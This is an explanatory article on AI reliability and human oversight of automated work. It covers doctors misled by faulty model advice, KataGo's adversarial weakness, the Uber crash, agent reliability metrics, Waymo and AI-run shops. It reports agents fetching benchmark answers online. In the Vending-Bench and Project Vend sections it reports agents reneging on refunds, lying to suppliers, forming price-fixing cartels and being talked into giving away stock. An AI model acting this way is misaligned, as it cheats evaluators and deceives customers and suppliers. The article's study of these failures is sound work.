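Physicians offered unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the faulty advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 20. The faulty advice also reduced the accuracy of physicians' first-choice diagnoses from 90.5 to 76.1 per cent. Using the model was optional, and about 70 per cent of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

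The scores cover all six cases, and both groups received sound advice on three of them. If the whole gap came from the other three, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the faulty advice left physicians worse off than working alone. It also doesn't show that checking weakens over time, because with only six cases, half of them containing errors, the physicians had no long run of good advice to make them complacent. They seem to have trusted the model from the start, as participants did in the persuasion experiments of Jones and colleagues. A working system that made far fewer errors would mislead doctors less often, but they would also have less reason to suspect the errors it did make.

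Telling reviewers where to look appears to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial in which 72 physicians worked on a similar task with a newer model. Half also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9. The benefit depends on the signals being right, so physicians who learn to trust a green light have another automated system to check.

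### Do skills fade?

The best-known modern test of Bainbridge's warning about lost practice is in colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools mark suspicious spots on the live video. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

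Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The date determined whether the tool was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6 points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

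Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. But the centres also became busier. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the heavier workload could have lowered detection instead. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

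Examinations with AI had a detection rate of 25.3 per cent, which was also below the rate before the tool arrived, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the tool helps doctors find adenomas, as many trials have found, then a heavier workload or a change in patients may have lowered detection both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that some of those trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it. Separating these explanations would have required a comparison with similar centres that became just as busy but didn't introduce AI.

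A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The trial counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian rates in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

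| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. The apparent gain that remained afterwards was largely due to which of them did the examinations, and it almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors. Experienced doctors' results barely changed from stage to stage. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last stage, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

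Both results may be right. The doctors in Poland worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once the tool is gone. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. It would be good news for a firm whose system fails for a month, but less reassuring for a firm whose staff switch between assisted and unassisted work every day.

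### Who answers for the mistake

Laws and internal policies often require a person to oversee automated decisions. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that they rely on people to judge reliably when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence suggests people mostly can't do. The policies may also make matters worse, because an agency can defend a poor system by pointing to the official who signs off its decisions. A signature that takes seconds, as in some insurers' reviews of medical claims, can satisfy such a rule.

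Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it. The public should be able to examine that case before the system goes into use. One objection is that imperfect review still prevents some harm, as when clinicians rejected wrong heart readings. Green's proposal allows for this, since an agency could measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch and publish the result.

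Anthropic also opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action an agent takes, arguing that they would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. It prefers to ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Its figures on permission prompts support the first part of that argument. But Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in lighter rules, and Green's demand for evidence applies to monitoring as much as to approval.

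Weak oversight also affects who gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that operators take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but operators believed it was closed because of a control panel light that showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, now flying by hand, put the aircraft into a stall. The pilots made serious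 mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming them alone leaves out the role of the automation, which had given them so little practice and then returned control at the worst moment.

Operators can be negligent, and some threat of blame may keep them alert. But the threat can't give a reviewer information that the system doesn't show her, and the film quiz described earlier suggests that higher stakes only slightly change how much people rely on AI. The careful invoice reviewer still approves 20 faulty payments a year, and the firm's records show her name on each one. An inquiry into one of those payments should also establish who gave her 100 invoices a day, what she could see when she approved the payment, and whether anyone had told her about the others she missed.

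## Why machine errors differ from human errors

Much of what a reviewer learns from years of checking invoices processed by people doesn't help in checking a machine's work. The reviewer knows that new clerks get foreign taxes wrong and that everyone gets careless late on a Friday. But a machine can misread a simple invoice straight after handling a difficult one correctly.

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes what makes human errors manageable. People mostly go wrong at the edge of what they know, so one mistake in calculus usually comes with others. They make more mistakes when they are tired, and they often admit when they don't know something. Organisations have built their controls around these patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers, hospital staff count the instruments after surgery, and bookkeepers enter each transaction twice.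 Language models seem to make errors on any subject. A model may correctly explain what makes a product profitable and still make a mistake about what money is. Its answers sound just as confident when they are wrong.

The difference matters when a firm decides what to check. Suppose it handles 19,000 easy invoices and 1,000 hard ones a year, and its software makes an error on 1 per cent of the easy ones and 5 per cent of the hard ones. That is 190 errors on easy invoices and 50 on hard ones. A manager who sends only the hard invoices to a reviewer, as would be sensible with a new clerk, leaves nearly four-fifths of the errors unchecked.

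Schneier and Sanders offer examples rather than measurements, and they probably overstate how random the errors are. They also point out that people share some of the models' oddities. For example, people answering opinion polls also give different answers when a question is reworded. A safer claim is that machine errors have patterns, but these often don't match what people find difficult.

### Where the odd mistakes come from

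A learned system can fit its training examples using any feature that happens to work, relevant or not. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a clear case. About a third of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred from another source. The networks could tell almost perfectly where an image came from, partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. A network could therefore predict pneumonia fairly well by recognising the hospital. Researchers call this a shortcut. It works as long as the images come from the same places, so an ordinary test on more of those images will not expose it.

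Systems also fail on inputs unlike their training data. A sales forecasting model trained on ordinary weeks learns to treat low sales as low demand. When a strike at the supplier empties the shelves of bottled water, sales fall to nothing, and the model may recommend a smaller order even though the shops have run out. Nothing in its output marks the week as unusual, because the model returns a number for any input it can process. The buyer may never have seen a strike either, but she knows that customers can't buy water when the shelves are empty.

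That kind of knowledge lets people catch their own mistakes. A buyer who started to order 20,000 cases of water, as the agent that confused cases with pallets did, would probably stop because she knows how big the warehouse is. A language model might state the warehouse's capacity correctly if asked, but nothing forces it to use that fact before it fills in the order form. Engineers can add a rule that blocks any order too large for the warehouse, but they can write such rules only for mistakes they have thought of. Asking a model to check its own work also helps somewhat, but Schneier and Sanders warn that the model may produce a plausible justification for a ridiculous answer.

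### A Go champion that amateurs can beat

Even a very capable system can have weaknesses of this sort. KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go mainly by playing millions of games against itself, is far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program specifically to beat it. That program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it didn't play Go well in general.

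Its most important method was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then gradually surround the ring from outside. A reasonably experienced player would notice that the ring was in danger, but KataGo typically didn't try to save it until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method by studying the games. Playing without computer help, he then won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo-based bot on a public server.

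Large rings of stones seldom appear when the Go program KataGo plays itself, so its training did little to correct errors in how it evaluates them. A learned method for judging whether a group is safe can work in nearly every position and still fail when the group forms a ring.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others: repeatedly training KataGo against new attackers, and building a Go program on a different type of network. Each helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91 per cent of games against the first, 81 per cent against the second and 78 per cent against the third. Most successful attacks were again variations on the ring. The developers had taught the program about particular rings but not the general idea, which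 a person grasps after a few examples.

This weakness hardly matters to someone who uses KataGo to study ordinary games, because exposing it requires an opponent who is looking for it. But a firm that lets software approve payments does have opponents looking for weaknesses. A fraudster can submit many slightly different invoices and keep using the kind that gets paid.

### The Uber test car

Unusual situations can be just as dangerous when nobody is trying to cause a failure. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct what its software had done and published the findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving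 System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. Stopping from that speed under hard braking takes roughly three seconds, so the car had time to stop. But the software changed its classification of her several times, starting with vehicle, then unknown object, then bicycle. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it treated her as stationary at some moments and as moving along the next lane at others. The software wasn't designed to account for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

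The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed the software to wait one second before taking emergency action, which left 0.2 seconds to respond.

A driver who can't tell whether a dark shape is a cyclist or a pedestrian can still see that something is moving into the road, and will slow down. The software had no equivalent judgement to use when its categories failed. The problem came partly from learned perception and partly from engineers' decisions to discard the earlier positions and add the one-second wait. Each decision may have seemed reasonable on its own, but together they left the car unable to respond to a fairly ordinary event.

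A safety driver was on board to catch such failures, but she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its safety drivers among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, which fits Elish's account of who takes the blame.

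### Measuring how reliably agents behave

Individual cases show how systems can fail but not how often. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the most thorough attempt to measure this for language-model agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They argue that an average success rate hides most of what a user needs to know. For example, two agents might each succeed 60 per cent of the time. If one always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100, a firm can give it those and keep the rest. If the other has a 60 per cent chance of success at every task, the firm can't tell in advance which attempts will fail.

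The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. The second set has 26 airline service requests from τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. The researchers left out the other 24 τ-bench airline requests because earlier work had found errors in them.

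Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then varied the conditions by rewriting the instructions with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users, altering the format of dates and database fields, and simulating faults such as timeouts in a fifth of tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model checked the records for rules the agent had broken, for example by refunding the wrong amount or failing to verify a customer's identity.

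To score consistency, they took the share of successful attempts at a task, p, and calculated

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four attempts out of five has p = 0.8, so its score is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes out of five give 0.04. Five successes give 1, and so do zero successes, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The researchers averaged this score over all tasks. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an earlier version of the paper used a formula that gave zero to any task with mixed results, so its consistency figures are not comparable with these.

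The tracker also publishes results for each model. The table compares three models on the airline tasks, using *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench*. A score of 1 is best in every row after the first.

| Airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency of outcome | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
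| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Runs without a broken rule | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Calibration and rule compliance both improved greatly between Claude 3 Haiku and the newer GPT-5.5. Claude 3 Haiku's stated confidence was off by 67 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.5's by 11. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in nearly two-thirds of its runs, compared with about 6 per cent for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5's violations were nearly as serious, with an average severity of 0.6 compared with 0.7 for Claude 3 Haiku, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. Across all the models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

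Consistency rose far less than the success rate, partly because the formula gives the same score to an agent that succeeds 20 per cent of the time as to one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The score is more informative about a single model. GPT-5.5 scored 0.83, which implies that it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in roughly five to seven of the 26 tasks, with nothing in the request to explain the difference. An airline that tested it once on each task would have counted many of those tasks as solved.

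Results were worse on GAIA, where the agent has many more ways to approach a task. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate there than their predecessors but no more reliable. Its page *Agent: GPT-5.5* gives a broader consistency score, which also covers the agent's steps and resource use, of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA. Newer models also got better at estimating their overall success rate on GAIA, but not at predicting which questions they would get wrong. A firm needs those predictions if it wants to send doubtful cases to a person.

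Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can find more ways to do a task, which makes its runs vary more. The agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

Rewording the instructions caused more trouble than technical faults did. Someone who asks for a flight on "Friday AM" instead of "Friday morning" would expect the same booking, yet on GAIA several models did markedly worse with reworded instructions. Almost all the models coped well with the simulated faults, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because the procedure the researchers describe automatically retries each faulty call up to three times. The probabilities given for that procedure imply that only about 2 per cent of calls ended in a failure that the agent had to deal with.

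The study has other limits. Its two sets of tasks are a narrow sample of office work, and with only 26 airline requests, a handful can change a model's score. The researchers used one agent program per benchmark, and a better one might be more reliable. Where they could, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output, so the same models may be less consistent in normal use. The newest model in the study came out in May 2026, so the results don't directly cover models released that autumn.

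The researchers also found that in many cases an agent had gone straight to a website that hosted GAIA's answers instead of working them out. They blocked the sites they knew of and removed the answers from a file that agents could open.

One objection to measuring reliability separately from capability is that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable, since an agent that is always right is always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but argue that current agents are far from perfect. Their results mostly support them, although the steady gains on airline tasks suggest that better models are also more reliable at structured work.

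### Small error rates in long jobs

An agent's job often consists of many steps, and a small chance of error at each one adds up. If every step must succeed, and errors are independent, then

chance of finishing correctly = (success rate per step)^(number of steps)

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes ten steps correctly about 90 per cent of the time, but 100 steps only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps correctly about 90 per cent of the time. A small improvement per step therefore makes a large difference to whether an agent can finish a long task, and it matters even more when the agent runs a shop for months and takes thousands of steps.

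An agent that notices its mistakes can do much better. If it makes an error on 1 per cent of steps but finds and fixes half of them, it completes a 100-step task 61 per cent of the time. If it fixes nine in ten, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Programming suits agents partly because a failed test reveals an error and the agent can try again. An agent that has sent a wrong order to a supplier may get no such signal, and may not be able to cancel it.

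An agent's errors can also make further errors more likely, because they stay in the record it rereads. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that models made more mistakes when the record already contained some. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, directly measures performance on long jobs. It gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and the 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. Both are measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the agent runs.

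The two can differ greatly. METR's first estimates for two models released in November 2025 were as follows.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.5 had by far the longer horizon at 50 per cent, but a slightly shorter one at 80 per cent. The margins of error are wide, from under two hours to over twenty for its 50 per cent horizon, so the small difference at 80 per cent means little. Newer models have much longer horizons, and METR's current tasks can't reliably measure the best of them. The gap between the two columns still matters for delegation, because a firm that read only the first might give the agent half-day jobs, half of which would fail. Even an 80 per cent success rate is far too low for payments that nobody checks.

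The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, suggested that agents might fail at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a person. This is the compounding formula with minutes instead of steps. It would make the 80 per cent horizon about a third of the 50 per cent one, or 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but METR estimated 27 minutes. The agent therefore failed more of the short tasks, and fewer of the long ones, than a constant rate would predict. One plausible reason is that the time a person needs is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model, much as Schneier and Sanders would expect.

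### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

A firm can prepare for a mistake that its software makes every time. If an agent always orders 100 cases too many, someone will notice and subtract 100. An agent that orders 100 too many on some days and 100 too few on others is harder to correct, even though its average order is right.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this distinction to study how models fail. They divide error into two parts:

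error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, which is bias squared plus variance. Suppose the right order is 400 cases and an agent orders 400 half the time and 600 the other half. Its average order is 500, so its bias is 100 and its bias squared is 10,000. Each order is 100 away from that average, so the variance is also 10,000, and half of the error is incoherent. The agent that always orders 100 too many would score 0, and the one that alternates around the right number would score 1.

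The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Errors in the longer attempts were clearly more incoherent than those in the shorter ones, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

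Larger models did not reliably make errors less incoherent. In the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became less incoherent with size, while errors on the hardest questions stayed about as incoherent or became more so, though that trend was noisy. The larger models made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of their remaining errors on hard questions was unpredictable.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics thought this went too far. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper blurs the technical and everyday meanings of incoherence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments don't settle whether the conclusion is right. Replying to RobertM, someone who appears to be one of the researchers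 agreed that some of the writing overstated the results' implications for AI safety. The dispute is mostly about far more powerful systems. A firm that delegates routine work needs only the measured result, though that result comes from models that are now more than a year old.

It also suggests a remedy. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten removed about nine-tenths of it. Schneier and Sanders likewise recommend asking a model the same question in several ways, which a person would find maddening. Before sending a water order, a firm could have an agent work it out five times and call the buyer if the answers disagree.

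Repeating a decision does not remove bias. KataGo would misjudge the ring in every game, and the five water orders would be identical if each contained the same mix-up of cases and pallets. A firm that uses agreement as its only check may become more confident in the wrong answer.

### People make mistakes too

One reply is that people also crash cars and pay bad invoices, so what matters is who makes fewer mistakes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, provides the best evidence for that view. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks at 56.7 million miles*. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They had 85 per cent fewer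 crashes involving a serious injury or death, with a margin of error from 39 to 99 per cent.

The researchers work for Waymo, which also chose where its cars drive, but they published their methods and the differences are too large to dismiss. Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one over the distance studied. For injuries, though, Waymo's cars appear to be much safer than human drivers, and a city that banned them because their errors look strange would probably have more injuries.

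Yet these cars have also failed at things that most drivers manage. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's cars passing such buses about twenty times. Waymo updated its software in November, but the district kept reporting violations. In December the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles, which meant updating their software again. Further reports followed, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026.

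Nobody was hurt, and many human drivers in Austin also pass stopped school buses. But the district said that drivers ticketed for it rarely get a second ticket. A person needs to be told only once what the flashing lights mean, but Waymo's engineers had to find out which combinations of bus, lights and road their software handled wrongly, and their first correction missed some. KataGo's developers had the same difficulty with the rings.

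On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. It later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage produced so many requests at once that remote staff couldn't answer them quickly, which left cars waiting in the road.

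Waymo's cautious procedure for broken traffic lights worked well when one light was out but failed when hundreds broke at once. Human drivers were also slow and confused that evening, but each could decide independently when to go, while Waymo's cars all ran the same software and relied on the same small group of people. A comparison of injury crashes would not include the blocked junctions.

The crash figures are compatible with the failures because the figures are averages and the failures happen in rare conditions. An average is the right basis for deciding whether a machine should do a job at all, but a city can't use it to predict which roads will be blocked in the next power cut, and a firm can't use it to choose which invoices to check. To find that out, they have to test the machine in conditions it rarely meets, since its record will look excellent until those conditions arise.

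## What happened when AI agents ran shops and managed stock

Since 2025, researchers have put AI agents in charge of small retail businesses for weeks or months at a time. The agents ordered stock, set prices and dealt with suppliers and customers, so these experiments are the most direct tests so far of handing logistics to AI. The first used a simulated vending machine. Later ones used a real fridge in an office and, from April 2026, a shop in San Francisco.

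### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is a simulation by the founders of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. Each agent starts with $500 and a vending machine with 12 slots, and pays a daily fee of $2. The agent can search the web, email suppliers, and check its storeroom and bank balance. For physical work, it instructs a second agent, which fills the machine, collects the cash and sets the prices. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather and the day of the week.

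The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its record, but it can keep notes. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee ten days in a row. The score is the total of the agent's cash, the cash still in the machine, and the unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model in the table ran the business five times.

| Player | Average score | Lowest score | Fewest items sold |
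|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

The best model earned far more than the human on average, but it sold nothing in at least one of its five runs. Its lowest score was the starting $500 minus twelve daily fees. Rabanser and colleagues measured the same inconsistency between runs, but here one bad run means the whole business fails.

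The scores also make agents that buy too much look better than they are. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one finished with more than $500 in cash, and it wasn't the one with the highest score. In the highest-scoring run, the agent kept ordering new products while earlier purchases sat in the storeroom. The human comparison is weak too, since it comes from one person who played for five hours.

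Most of the collapses began when an agent read an expected delivery date in a supplier's email and, on that morning, assumed the goods had arrived. It told its helper to load them, but deliveries could arrive later in the day, so the helper reported an error. The agent then tried to fix a problem that didn't exist, where a person would have waited or checked again in the afternoon.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that it was closing the business, then noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. After misreading a delivery, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages writing about using its tools instead of calling them. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action at one second's notice over goods that had already arrived. Recovery was rare, though one run of Gemini 2.0 Flash eventually noticed the date on an old delivery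 email and went back to selling.

A shortage of memory doesn't explain these failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its record filled up, and across the models, the date the record filled up was almost unrelated to the date sales stopped. GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it a longer record to read.

### "Do whatever it takes"

The current version of the test lasts a full simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists the additions as dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock no longer counts.

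Newer models last the year and make money. V2 Radio's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a news report from February 2026, gives average balances of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. Later in 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, which TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* calls a record. Several agents compete in that version of the test, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the others. Andon Labs estimates, by calculation rather than by having a person play, that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, nearly eight times what Opus 4.6 made.

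How Opus 4.6 made its money attracted more attention than how much it made. Its instructions were to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after one year. It offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then decided against paying it. Claude World, drawing on Andon Labs' report, adds that the model's end-of-year review listed "refund avoidance" among its successes. Opus 4.6 also got a 40 per cent price cut by telling a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, when it had also ordered from their competitors. In the competitive version, it recruited the three rival agents into a price-fixing cartel.

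Even if the agent was following its instructions, an owner who gave a human manager the same instructions would still expect the manager to obey the law, and price-fixing between competitors is a crime in the United States. The score also leaves out much of what such conduct would cost a real firm, because it is the bank balance at the end of the first year and a lawsuit might not come until the second.

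Later models have not steadily improved on this. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely dropped these tactics and that Claude Fable 5 brought them back. Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper rival quote that didn't exist, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Opus 5 made its record balance while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Other companies' models also used such tactics. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

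*AutoVend* (2026) points out that an agent's final balance cannot show why it succeeded or failed. The paper lists newer tests that track an agent's individual decisions, or have it run a supermarket or several online stores. All of these tests still use simulated customers.

### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Real customers behaved less predictably. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs let an agent nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in early 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, decided what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge, and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs staff filled the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

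Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order harmful items, but it lost money. When offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could take the same drink for free. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The biggest loss came after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube. Others wanted one too, and Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

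Customers could also talk Claudius into discounts and free goods. An employee pointed out that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but offered them again within days.

On 31 March 2025, the shop's AI agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and later claimed to have visited the Simpsons' home address to sign a contract. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it sent repeated emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not establish what triggered the episode or why it ended.

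### What better models and procedures changed

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius now had a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It could collect payment before placing an order, but it could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to approve every purchase. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

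According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was simply requiring Claudius to look up both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic.

A second agent, added as chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but this agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages until morning about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses, so the second agent was a poor check on the first. An agent that only designed and sold branded goods worked better, partly because its job was clearly separate.

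It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept altering the set-up. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which may explain some of the improvement.

Claudius was still easy to mislead. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague mentioned a 1958 American law banning onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who reported it as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, after someone claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for him.

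### The newsroom trial

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try to break both versions. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

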